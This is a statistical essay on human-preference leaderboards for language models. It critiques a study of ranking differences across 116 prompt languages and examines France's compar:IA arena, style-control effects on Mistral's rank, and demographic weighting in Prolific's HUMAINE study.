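A researcher could test for real differences between languages by shuffling the language labels in the existing data. The researcher would keep the models and result of every vote, reassign the languages at random and recalculate the disagreement between languages. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times would show how much disagreement arises by chance. If the real labels produce more disagreement than nearly all the shuffled ones, language, or something that varies with it, affects the votes.

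The reversal rate is the wrong quantity to calculate in such a test, because it ignores the size of the differences. A standard alternative for one pair of models is:

H = Σ n_k (p_k − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Here n_k is the number of votes in language k, p_k is the first model's win rate in that language, and p is its win rate across all four languages combined. If language has no effect, H averages about 3 for a pair, one less than the number of languages. The total over 253 pairs would then be about 759, with a standard deviation of about 39. If the true win rates in each language typically differed from the pair's average by 5 points, the total would rise by about 175, more than four standard deviations. So the release probably contains enough votes to tell whether language affects win rates across the pairs as a whole, but too few to tell which pairs are affected.

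The shuffle would have to move labels with whole sessions, so that a visitor who votes many times doesn't count as many independent visitors. It would also have to move them only between sessions from the same week, because the language mix and the available models changed over the 100 days. Moondra and colleagues come closest to this test, by comparing language groups with random groups of votes from the same release. The comparison is fair only if the random groups match the language groups in size, since small groups produce more extreme results.

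Finding out which models a language group prefers would take many more votes per pair. Distinguishing a measured win rate of 55% from an even split takes about 384 votes on Chinese prompts per pair, 38 times the average in this study. A win rate of 60% takes about 96.

Even the million votes in Arena's 2026 Russian ranking fall far short of this, because they are spread over 76,245 possible pairs of models. That is about 13 votes per pair, slightly fewer than the 14 that Khalaf and colleagues had for Russian. An arena could get far more precise results by repeatedly pairing a handful of leading models against each other in one language.

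## A study of 116 prompt languages

In May 2026, Moondra and colleagues analysed the same 2025 vote release but kept all its languages, not only the four most common. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties between 52 models, the newest from July 2025, on prompts in 116 languages. They conclude that the pooled ranking is "largely misleading" because it averages over groups of voters who agree among themselves but disagree with other groups.

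Pooling can hide such groups. But most of the study's headline figures would be about the same if every language shared one ranking, and the rest depend on rankings fitted to very few votes.

The study fits a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each language, each of 25 language families, each of ten task labels such as maths or creative writing, and combinations such as Arabic prompts about code. Excluding groups with fewer than 50 votes leaves 388 group rankings, or 389 with the pooled ranking.

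Most languages have few votes. *mR3* (2025), which uses the same release to train automated judges, reports that 52% of the data is in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The other 112 languages share the remaining quarter, averaging about 250 usable votes each. They include Latin, Volapük and Klingon, so some labels probably come from software misidentifying the language of short or garbled prompts.

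### Votes that cancel

Moondra and colleagues count a vote for model A over model B as cancelled if it can be matched with a vote for B over A. By this measure, 72.28% of decisive votes cancel, which they take as a sign of conflicting opinions.

But votes cancel whenever the better model loses some of them. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, B's 36 wins cancel 36 of A's, so 72 votes cancel and 28 remain. The published figure therefore means that the better model of a pair wins about 64% of decisive votes on average. That could happen because Polish and English voters disagree, or because A gives the better answer to 64% of prompts and all voters recognize it. Two votes that cancel usually concern different prompts and answers, so the voters needn't disagree about anything.

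The observed 72% cancellation is almost exactly what would result if all 116 languages shared the pooled ranking. The study lists scores for 20 of the 52 models, and these suggest that two models picked at random are about 75 points apart. The better one would then win about 61% of votes with ties counted as half wins, or 63% of decisive votes, so about 74% of decisive votes would cancel. Sampling error makes measured results a little more lopsided than the true ones, which lowers the expected figure to roughly 73%.

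### How confident a pooled ranking should be

The pooled ranking gives the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of votes. Moondra and colleagues count this as a failure, but a ranking should give probabilities near 50% when two models are closely matched. If A beats B 55% of the time, 55% is the right prediction, and 90% would be worse.

A ranking predicts a 70% chance of winning for a model that is 147 points ahead of its opponent, and few pairs of models are that far apart. With scores spread as they are in the pooled ranking, a single ranking shared by all voters would give the winner at least a 70% chance in roughly 9% of votes. As the study acknowledges, Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, and this lowers the figure further.

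The study's conversion table also makes the pooled ranking look less informative than it is. The error that turns a 57% win rate into 53% at 50 points is much larger for wide gaps:

| Gap | Where it occurs | Study's conversion | Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 1st to 50th on Arena's site, May 2026 | 53% | 57% |
| 268 points | 1st to 50th in the analysed votes | 66% | 82% |
| 277 points | 1st to 52nd in the analysed votes | 67% | 83% |

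According to the abstract, win probabilities within the top 50 are "at most 0.53". That number comes from the first row, which describes Arena's live website almost a year after the analysed votes, when the list was several times longer. In the analysed votes, first place (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,144) and fiftieth place (GPT-4o mini, 876) are 268 points apart, which gives a win probability of 66% even under the study's own formula.

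Two checks show that Arena's scale is the right one for these scores. First, LMArena's software, run on the same release, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro 63 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, close to the study's gap of 72. On the scale of the study's conversion table, that 63-point gap would be about 145 points. Second, the 10.3% figure would be zero if the conversion table applied, because no pair of models would reach 70%.

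The 268-point gap within the top 50 models is far beyond sampling error, since LMArena's margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 6.5 points. The abstract's description of these models as "statistically indistinguishable" is therefore wrong.

A single set of scores describes the pooled results well. Bakshi and colleagues measured how far the results between pairs of models in this release differ from such scores, and found only 1.13 times the variance expected by chance. In the older votes from 2023 and 2024, the ratio was 1.71. The close fit in this release means that the low confidence of the pooled ranking is mostly justified. It doesn't mean that languages agree, because a stable mix of conflicting languages would also give stable pooled results.

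### Rankings fitted to 50 votes

The study's main evidence that language matters is that rankings for individual languages separate the models much more clearly than the pooled ranking does. Grouping by language widens the gap between the best and worst models' scores by "two orders of magnitude". Moondra and colleagues interpret a wide gap as agreement within the group.

Two orders of magnitude above 277 points is about 28,000 points, which on Arena's scale means odds of 10^69 to 1. No set of human votes could establish such odds. They appear when the data contain too few votes to determine the scores. If a language model wins all its votes in a group, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as that model's score rises, without limit, and the software stops at some very large number.

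This is almost unavoidable with only 50 votes. Linking 52 models through comparisons takes at least 51 different pairings, so a group with the minimum 50 votes can't connect them all. If such a group's votes were spread at random over the possible pairs and decided by coin toss, the best-fitting ranking would still agree with at least 42 of the 50 on average.

Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian prompts for creative writing. One version of Llama 4 beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted ranking still orders all four, with Llama first, o3 second, Amazon's model third and GPT-4.1 mini last. They list such gaps in the data as a limitation, but the gaps undermine the main result because they produce the wide spreads.

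The problem is milder in larger groups. In a group of 250 votes, each model has about ten, and its score has a standard error of about 110 points, while the models' true scores have a standard deviation of about 66 points. The scores in such a group would be spread roughly twice as widely as in the pooled ranking, even if its voters agreed with everyone else.

The study then tests each group ranking on the votes used to fit it. Because its 51 adjustable differences are fitted to those votes, a group ranking will predict them better than the pooled ranking does. The higher winner probabilities and lower prediction errors reported for language groups therefore can't show that these rankings would predict new Thai or Hungarian votes.

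Other researchers set much higher minimums. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable separate ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, 60 to 100 times the study's threshold. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) divides Arena prompts into 30 clusters and uses regularised fits, which pull scores away from extremes, but still keeps only five models for its experiment, each with at least five comparisons in every cluster.

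One visitor could even supply a whole group, since the longest session, at 118 votes, is more than twice the study's minimum.

### The random and hourly groups

Moondra and colleagues also fit rankings to random groups of votes and to votes grouped by hour, and find much smaller spreads than in the language groups. This control could separate the effect of language from chance. If the random groups were the same size as the language groups, overfitting alone couldn't explain the difference.

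The study does not report the size of the random and hourly groups. "Hourly" could mean the same hour of the day across all 100 days, which gives about 4,500 votes per group, or a single hour on a single day, which gives about 45. A group of 4,500 votes would have a much smaller spread than a language with 250 votes simply because it has more votes. Groups of about 50 votes would be a fair comparison for the smallest languages, and their smaller spread would be evidence that votes in one language have something in common.

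The results for tasks suggest that group size matters a great deal. Rankings by task alone look much like the pooled ranking, and task groups are large. Even maths, one of the rarer labels, accounts for about 7% of prompts, or several thousand votes. When the study divides tasks by language, the groups become small and the spreads wide. Moondra and colleagues infer that language matters more than task, but small groups would produce the same pattern even if neither mattered.

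A fair control would match each language in size, weeks and sessions, and also in the pairs of models compared, because a language whose votes fall on rarely compared models will produce more extreme scores.

### Grok 4 in Afro-Asiatic languages

The study's most striking example of a leading model that serves one group badly is xAI's Grok 4. It ranks third in the pooled votes but last of 52 models for prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

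Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025 and the released data end on 25 July, so it had about two weeks to collect votes. LMArena's margin of error for Grok 4 suggests it received between 1,000 and 2,000. If 1% of those were in Afro-Asiatic languages, it had 10 to 20 votes in that family. A model that has only a handful of votes and loses them all ranks last, whatever its quality. The study also gives more weight to votes between models that are rarely compared, so each loss by a new model such as Grok 4 can count heavily.

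Even with only 10 to 20 votes, a fall from third to last would be surprising for a model and family chosen in advance. But there are five leading models and up to 25 families, so the study had as many as 125 chances to find an extreme result. Arabic speakers may really have disliked Grok 4's answers, but testing that would take new votes.

The same caution applies to the finding that the top five models move by 5 to 14 places on average between the pooled ranking and the family rankings. If a family had 500 votes and its voters agreed perfectly with everyone else, sampling error alone would move those models by roughly 7 to 11 places.

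### How five rankings cover 96% of votes

Moondra and colleagues propose a small portfolio of rankings instead of a single ranking. They define a ranking's error on a vote as the probability it gave to the losing model. A ranking covers a vote if its error is at most a chosen limit, λ. With λ = 0.35, for example, the ranking must have given the winner at least a 65% chance. A portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does.

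To choose a portfolio, they use a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no rankings and mark every vote as uncovered.
2. Count how many uncovered votes each of the 389 rankings would cover.
3. Add the ranking with the highest count and mark its votes as covered.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the portfolio covers the target share of votes, here 95%.

The greedy choice isn't always the smallest possible portfolio, so they also use integer programming, which looks for the smallest one directly. The two methods give similar sizes:

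| λ | Chance the winner must get | Rankings, greedy | Rankings, integer programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 65% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 7 | 7 |

Five rankings cover over 96% of votes, while the pooled ranking covers 21% at the same limit. Moondra and colleagues conclude that nearly all users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

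Five random rankings would do as well. Suppose each puts the models in a random order with very large gaps between them. For any vote, each ranking has a 50% chance of favouring the actual winner, and if it does, it favours that winner with near certainty. The chance that at least one of the five is right is:

1 − (1/2)^5 = 96.9%

A ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote between models with sufficiently different scores, because whichever model won, one of the two rankings would have confidently predicted it. The pair would do this without containing any information about anyone's preferences.

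The pooled ranking can't score well on this measure because the gaps between its models' scores are realistic. A ranking shared by all voters, with the same spread of scores, would cover roughly 19% of votes at λ = 0.35, close to the 21% observed. Multiplying every pooled score by 100 would keep the models in the same order but raise coverage to about 63%, the share of decisive votes that the higher-ranked model wins. The multiplied scores would contain no more information about voters, and predictions based on them would be far too confident.

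The rankings that the greedy algorithm selects also don't seem to correspond to clusters of users. At λ = 0.35 they come from Thai prompts, Dutch prompts tagged for creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code, and Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge. At λ = 0.05 the list includes Malay and Latin. More than half of the covered votes are on English prompts, but none of these rankings was fitted to English votes. English-speaking visitors are unlikely to divide into groups that share the tastes of, for example, Thai speakers and Arabic-speaking programmers. Small groups have the most extreme scores, which cover the most votes when λ is low, so the algorithm tends to select them.

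At the other end of the table, a ranking needs to avoid strong predictions that turn out wrong. There, the greedy algorithm picks English prompts about code, a large group whose ranking must make predictions nearly as weak as those of the pooled ranking. If agreement within a language produced wide spreads, the spread for English should be wide too.

A better test would use only the prompt's language and task to choose the ranking for each vote, before looking at the result. A Thai ranking would then get credit only for predicting new Thai votes.

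### The six-model portfolio

The study also selects portfolios of language models. Its abstract reports that six models cover twice as many votes as the top six in the pooled ranking. A voter compares only two models, so Moondra and colleagues have to guess what the same voter would think of the others. For each vote, they weight the rankings by how well they predicted it:

weight of ranking r = p_r / Σ p_s

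Here p_r is the probability that ranking r gave to the actual winner, and the sum runs over all the rankings. The weighted rankings then give an estimate of the chance that another model would have beaten that winner. At λ = 0.20, a model covers the vote if this chance is at least 80%.

| How the models are chosen | First model and its coverage | Coverage of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the pooled ranking | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10.6% | 20.9% |
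| Integer programme | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.2% | 39.3% |
| Greedy | DeepSeek R1, 29.5% | 61.1% |

The rows measure coverage differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro covers 10.6% of votes in one row and 16.2% in another, although the model, the votes and the limit are the same. For that model, the change in measurement raises coverage by a factor of 1.5. The integer programme's six models have 1.9 times the coverage of the pooled top six, so most of that reported gain could come from how the study measures coverage.

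Coverage also depends on how often Arena showed a model, because a model automatically covers every vote it won. The average model won 1.9% of the decisive votes, so six average models cover about 11% before any estimate of voters' tastes. In the pooled list, o3 adds 4.2 percentage points and Grok 4 only 0.8, though both have a score of 1,093. LMArena's error estimates imply that o3 had about five times as many votes as Grok 4, which matches the difference in coverage. That difference comes from Arena's schedule and Grok 4's release date, and has little to do with which voters each model would satisfy.

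Offering several models may still be a good idea. The greedy six are DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Grok 3, which come from five companies. People might well be happier with a choice among these models than with any one of them. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to let voters choose, or assign models by language and collect new votes.

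### Differences that hold up on new votes

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* provides better evidence that one ranking doesn't suit every prompt. Frick and colleagues trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to produce a separate set of Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. They tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held back from training. The best version's improvement over the pooled ranking in predicting these votes was several times the pooled ranking's improvement over giving every outcome equal odds.

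They also tried the method on live voters. For nine days in January 2025, their system competed in Arena, sending each prompt to the model it predicted would do best. It scored 25 points above the previous leader, an experimental version of Gemini, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. So differences between prompts are useful, but the gain over the best single model was modest. The system chooses a model based on the whole prompt, including its topic and difficulty, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from language.

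Bakshi and colleagues found a similar sign of real variation in the 2025 votes. They sorted prompts into 20 topics and looked at where each model did better or worse than its overall score predicted. Different versions of the same model tended to share strong and weak topics, which sampling error alone wouldn't cause. The correlation between them was 0.34 higher than between unrelated models.

One of Moondra and colleagues' own results suggests that preferences differ fairly little between languages. Among languages with at least 100 votes, they found almost no relation between the number of votes and how well the pooled ranking covers the language. English dominates the pooled ranking, so if voters in other languages had strongly conflicting preferences, the ranking should cover small languages less well than English. Coverage does vary between individual languages, but with 100 votes its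 standard error is about 5 percentage points, so we should expect a good deal of variation.

A sensible ranking for a small language would combine its own votes with the pooled scores. The standard way to do this gives the language's own result a weight of:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the typical size of real differences between a language and the pool, and σ is the standard error of a model's score in that language. The pooled score gets the remaining weight. If τ is 30 points, an assumption that corresponds to a 4-point change in win rate, the weights come out as follows:

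| Group | Usable votes | Standard error of a model's score | Weight on the group's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56,000 | 7 points | 94% |
| Polish | 11,000 | 17 points | 76% |
| Average small language | 250 | 112 points | 7% |
| Smallest group allowed | 50 | 250 points | 1% |

On these figures, Polish has enough votes for a ranking based mostly on its own votes. For a language with 250 votes, the pooled ranking is still the best available guide to which model its speakers will prefer, so a model that seems to fall from third place to last in that language should move down only slightly.

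## The French government's arena, compar:IA

The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, mainly for people who write in French. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened it to the public in October 2024. Its July 2026 data release contains 137,293 French votes with a clear winner, more than twice the number in Arena's December 2025 French ranking.

The rankings on compar:IA and Arena differ by more than sampling error can explain. The French language may not be the main reason, because compar:IA's ranking is no closer to Arena's French ranking than to Arena's overall ranking.

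### How a comparison works and who votes

Comparisons work much as they do on Arena. Visitors don't need an account but must agree to the reuse of their data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of feedback, a reaction to a single message and a vote on the whole conversation. The site then reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy they used.

The pairs aren't always random. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that 72% of the decisive French votes came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that visitors chose themselves. The site still hides which model wrote each answer, but a visitor who chose the two models may be able to guess. Zilinskas works on the platform and is an author of both papers.

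By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had received more than 300,000 visitors and 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French and 9% in English. The vote total depends on what the operators count. Their paper reports more than 250,000 votes, apparently including reactions to single messages, while compar:IA's home page showed 226,277 in June 2026.

Little is known about the voters, because the site doesn't ask for their age, occupation or location, and the released data doesn't show which votes came from the same visitor. Schools and universities use the site widely, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through PIX, a national platform for digital skills. Science and education account for 32% of the topic labels. The operators suspect that visitors avoid confidential or work-related questions because any prompt may be published.

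### Mistral's place in the ranking

The operators published their first ranking in November 2025, after developing it with PEReN, the government's centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model and counts votes and reactions since the launch.

Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first, according to aivancity's *Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty*. It was still second in the ranking of 16 June 2026 in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, where developer, size and release month identify these models:

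| Model | Place in November 2025 | Place in June 2026 | Score in June | Votes in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral) | 1st | 2nd | 1,146 | 5,604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2nd | 4th | 1,134 | 3,081 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 3rd | 9th | 1,119 | 6,362 |
| Qwen 3 Max (Alibaba) | 4th | 7th | 1,119 | 3,039 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 7th | 57th | 1,019 | 3,148 |

A Google model from December 2025 led in June with 1,153 points. Its 7-point lead over Mistral Medium corresponds to a 51% win rate, and Mistral Medium's rank interval ran from first to about ninth. Another Mistral model, also from December 2025, was third.

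Mistral Medium's lead over some well-known rivals is too large to be due to chance. Mistral Medium scored 70 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 4,677 votes, and would win about 60% of comparisons between the two.

The fall of gpt-oss-120b shows how unstable an early rank can be. In June, 56 models ranked above it, and only 29 of them were newer. The other 27 came out before November 2025, so many of them must have overtaken it, unless compar:IA added them late.

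In one of the reversals in the 2025 Arena votes, only English-language voters preferred Gemma 3 to Llama 4 Maverick. In compar:IA's June scores, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 leads Maverick by 83 points, with thousands of votes for each model. French voters therefore agree with the English-language voters on this pair, and Arena's Russian ranking also places Gemma 3 higher.

### The same models on Arena

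Mistral's high place on compar:IA doesn't clearly conflict with Arena's French ranking. In that ranking, the interval for the highest-placed Mistral model in December 2025 was so wide that the model could have been as popular as it was on compar:IA, or much less popular.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings of models that appear in both compar:IA's July 2026 release and Arena's rankings of 16 July, using rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. They published the correlations but not the matched models' places on Arena, so readers can't tell which models French voters rate differently.

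| Versions compared | Arena overall, 49 models | Arena French, 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adjusted for style | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Only Arena adjusted | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Both adjusted | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Sampling error can't explain a correlation as low as 0.79 with Arena's overall ranking. Most models on compar:IA have more than a thousand votes, and their scores span several hundred points. If voters on the two sites had the same preferences, the correlation should be above about 0.95.

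If language were the main cause of the difference, compar:IA's ranking should match Arena's French ranking much better than it matches Arena's overall ranking, but it matches both about equally well. This is a fairly weak test, because a correlation based on 40 models has a margin of error of about ±0.12 and the two columns use different sets of models. Noise in Arena's French scores also slightly lowers the correlations in the second column. But a large effect of language should still have been visible.

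### The effect of style

By 27 July 2026, compar:IA was adjusting its public ranking for length and formatting by default. Visitors could switch the adjustment off, which changed the places of several leading models:

| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (OpenAI) | 47th | 1st |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2nd | 28th |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google) | 4th | 4th |
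| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5th | 12th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 15th | 27th |

These changes look larger than they are because the scores are close together. In the June ranking, only 68 points separated second place from 28th. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the released votes for formatting alone, the predicted winner changed in 5.3% of the comparisons.

They also measured which features of an answer are associated with winning, controlling for the model that wrote it. When two models are otherwise evenly matched, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text wins about 53% of the time, and one with a vocabulary one standard deviation more varied wins about 54%. Bold text matters more when people vote after a single exchange, as they do in 89% of cases. In a simpler analysis of formatting alone, the corresponding win rate for bold text was 57% after one exchange and 52% after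 several.

Mistral's models use a lot of formatting. Adjusting for it dropped the company's large model of December 2025 from 3rd to 24th and its small model of March 2026 from 9th to 33rd. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025) advertises improved "tone" as well as performance, so the company may have aimed for answers that people enjoy reading.

Style is therefore the best-supported explanation for Mistral's high rank on compar:IA, but it explains less of the difference between the compar:IA and Arena rankings. Adjusting both rankings for style raised their correlation only from 0.79 to 0.81 overall and slightly lowered it for French. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

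It's also unclear whether the adjustment for formatting removes a bias or part of an answer's quality, since good structure can make an answer more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both versions of the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. The correlation was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it, so the adjustment didn't make the ranking a better guide to ability. To find out which it removes, a researcher would need to show some voters an answer with formatting and others the same answer without it.

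The unadjusted ranking is more relevant to someone choosing a model for French users. In July, Mistral Medium ranked second and GPT-5.3 ranked 47th. Based on the June scores, a model ranked second would beat one ranked 47th in about 65% of comparisons.

### Does Mistral have an advantage in French?

The AI school aivancity criticised the first ranking for measuring perception, and pointed out that users' votes don't show whether an answer is true. It also argued that models trained on French text, such as Mistral's, have a clear advantage. In the same article, the school recommends its own competing ranking as the most "unbiased" one available to French speakers.

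The operators agree with much of this. They state on their ranking page that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences, not factual accuracy, and that the ranking isn't an official recommendation. Plushcap's *Classement compar:IA*, a summary of the operators' launch post, reports that they were considering separate rankings by theme and question complexity.

The claim about French training fits Mistral's older models poorly. Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model of July 2024 has 773 points on compar:IA, while a smaller Meta model from the same month has 872. At those scores, the Mistral model would win only 36% of comparisons between the two. A larger Mistral model from April 2024 ranks 108th of 112. If being French or being made by a French company were enough to win these votes, the older models should also do well. But Mistral could have improved its models' French since then.

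Artificial Analysis' *Idioma Francês*, which measures reasoning in French, doesn't show an advantage for Mistral either. The five highest scores belong to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But all five are at 93 or 94, so the test barely separates them, and a model can reason well in French while writing it awkwardly.

Voters on compar:IA don't always prefer the more capable model. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks above Gemini 3.1 Pro with or without style control, although Pro scores 155 on the Epoch index and Flash scores 140. Everyday questions may be too easy to show the difference, or voters may prefer Flash's answers for other reasons, such as speed.

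### What the released data can test

Each conversation has a topic label, so a researcher could easily check whether Mistral's advantage depends on the mix of questions by ranking the models separately on topics such as science, politics and cooking. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text is associated with winning in all 14 subjects they studied, but they don't report how the models rank in each.

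Differences in method are just as easy to test. Unlike Arena, compar:IA counts reactions to single messages. A researcher could recalculate the ranking from full votes alone, or from random pairs alone, which would exclude votes from people who knew which two models they were comparing. *Ranking LLMs based on 180k French votes (French government's AI arena)*, by simon-inta, links to a notebook that already reproduces the original ranking.

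The votes on English prompts could help isolate the effect of language, because the site and the models are the same and many of the voters are probably French. If users vote on English prompts as often as on French ones, there should be about 13,000 decisive votes on English prompts. That is only about 235 per model, but the 12 Mistral models together would have about 2,800, enough to measure their combined win rate to within about 2 percentage points. If Mistral does equally well on English prompts, the quality of its French is unlikely to be the reason for its rank.

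Other explanations can't be tested with the available data, which don't show whether students vote differently from other visitors or whether a few people cast many of the votes. The data also don't fully record how each model was set up. Termignon and colleagues say that open models initially ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, while proprietary ones usually had one. Chocolatine, a small model whose two versions rank 109th and 111th, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. Some outside providers may also have run compressed versions of open models without saying so. These problems could make an open model look worse on compar:IA than on Arena even if voters on both had identical tastes.

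### Extending the arena to smaller languages

The operators are adapting compar:IA for Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania, and Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) lists interfaces in all three countries' languages. By February 2026, the site had received 1,240 prompts in Danish and fewer than 235 each in Swedish and Lithuanian, which is too few for separate rankings.

The operators aim for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each language. Even with 10,000 votes in a language, each of 112 models would get only about 180. On Arena, a model with that few votes has a margin of error of about ±47 points. A new arena limited to 20 models would get 1,000 votes per model from the same total, which would reduce the margin to about ±20 points.

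## Age, ethnicity, politics and country in the HUMAINE study

Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies, runs the HUMAINE arena with its own participants and knows their age, ethnicity, politics and country. This makes it possible to check whether older and younger people prefer different models, which can't be done with votes from Arena and compar:IA because they don't record who their voters are. Petrova and colleagues, who work at Prolific, published the HUMAINE results at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

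In the HUMAINE study, a model's rank changes about twice as much with voters' age as with their ethnicity or politics. But according to Prolific's June 2026 report, *The State of HUMAINE*, demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. The two findings are compatible, because a difference large enough to give two groups different winners can account for as little as 1% of the variation in votes. The 1% figure also has little to do with which models people prefer, since the only measurement behind it is of how much they write in optional comments.

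### How HUMAINE collects votes

Prolific recruited people in the US and UK to fill 22 demographic groups, or strata:

| Trait | US groups | UK groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Asian, Hispanic | White, Black, Asian, other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

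Participants choose their own topic and send each message to two anonymous models, shown side by side. They must take at least three turns before voting, and the median conversation has six. HUMAINE's votes may therefore depend less on formatting than compar:IA's, most of which follow a single exchange.

After the conversation, participants give five ratings, choosing A, B or tie for each. Four are about task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust and safety. The fifth is for the overall winner, and the results below use this rating unless stated otherwise. The task takes about 15 minutes, and Prolific pays £9 an hour. An AI model monitors the messages for signs of low effort. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings, and Prolific removed them.

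Each of the 22 groups has its own tournament. An algorithm called TrueSkill picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, so most votes are between models of similar strength. This makes the ranking more precise for a given number of votes.

Petrova and colleagues report 23,404 participants, 28 models and 119,890 ratings. At five ratings per comparison, that makes 23,978 comparisons. The participant count may include some people several times, because people could take part more than once. An earlier version of the paper reported 21,352 participants, but Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the project, gives that figure as the number of completed sets of ratings. The statistical model has no term for the individual voter, so repeat votes may make its intervals too narrow.

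### From ratings to a census-weighted ranking

The ranking starts with one strength score, θ, for each language model, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. Petrova and colleagues then add an adjustment, u, for each demographic group. A model can be slightly stronger among US voters aged 18 to 34, for example, and slightly weaker among UK Conservatives. For a particular voter, A's advantage over B is:

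η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here u_A is the sum of A's adjustments for that voter's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. If Prolific has no data on one of a voter's traits, the adjustment for that trait is zero.

The advantage then gives the probability of each outcome, including a tie:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

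P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

Each of the five ratings has its own ν, and a larger ν means more ties. People called a tie in about 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner and in 65% when rating trust and safety. For two equally strong models, those rates correspond to ν = 0.22 and ν = 3.7.

Suppose A's strength score is 0.05 higher than B's. The age adjustments favour A by 0.15 among voters aged 18 to 34 and favour B by 0.15 among those over 55, and the other adjustments are zero. With ν = 0.22, the formula gives:

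| Voter's age | Advantage η | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.137 | 51.2% | 9.9% | 38.9% |
| 55+ | −0.037 | 43.4% | 10.0% | 46.6% |

The younger group prefers A and the older group prefers B, although A has the higher strength score.

The adjustments are hard to measure. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, presumably counting its members' comparisons in all tournaments. That gives each language model roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per group, so its win rate within a group has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

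The method shrinks the adjustments towards zero to avoid treating noise as a difference in taste. All the adjustments for one trait share a scale, τ, which the software estimates from the votes. If age groups differ consistently, τ for age is large and the age adjustments keep most of their size. If the differences look like noise, τ is small and the adjustments shrink almost to zero. The method starts by assuming that τ is about 1/12 on average, which means that belonging to a group typically changes a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points. The estimate can move away from this starting value if the votes support a different one.

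The last step is to reweight the groups. Prolific recruited groups of similar size, but real populations aren't balanced in this way. For each trait, Petrova and colleagues average a model's adjustments using the groups' population shares, w, as weights:

θ_pop = θ + (Σ w_g u_g) / √3

The sum runs over all groups. Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census records political party, so the political weights must come from another source.

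Reweighting usually has a small effect. For example, a model might have adjustments of +0.15 for voters aged 18 to 34, zero for the middle group and −0.15 for those over 55. If the three groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of adults, the weighted average is −0.018. Divided by √3, this lowers the model's win rate against an equal opponent by about half a percentage point.

Reweighting also cannot correct for traits outside the three that HUMAINE uses. Petrova and colleagues suggest adding gender, education and socioeconomic status. Even then, census weights could not correct for any differences between people who sign up for paid online studies and others of the same age. A 70-year-old who signs up is probably more comfortable with computers than most 70-year-olds.

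A model's published score is its expected number of points from one match against each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The average score is 13.5.

### Rankings by age

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 came second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed, with scores too close to separate reliably. In HUMAINE's June 2026 ranking of 51 models, three newer Gemini models and Claude Fable 5 were ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

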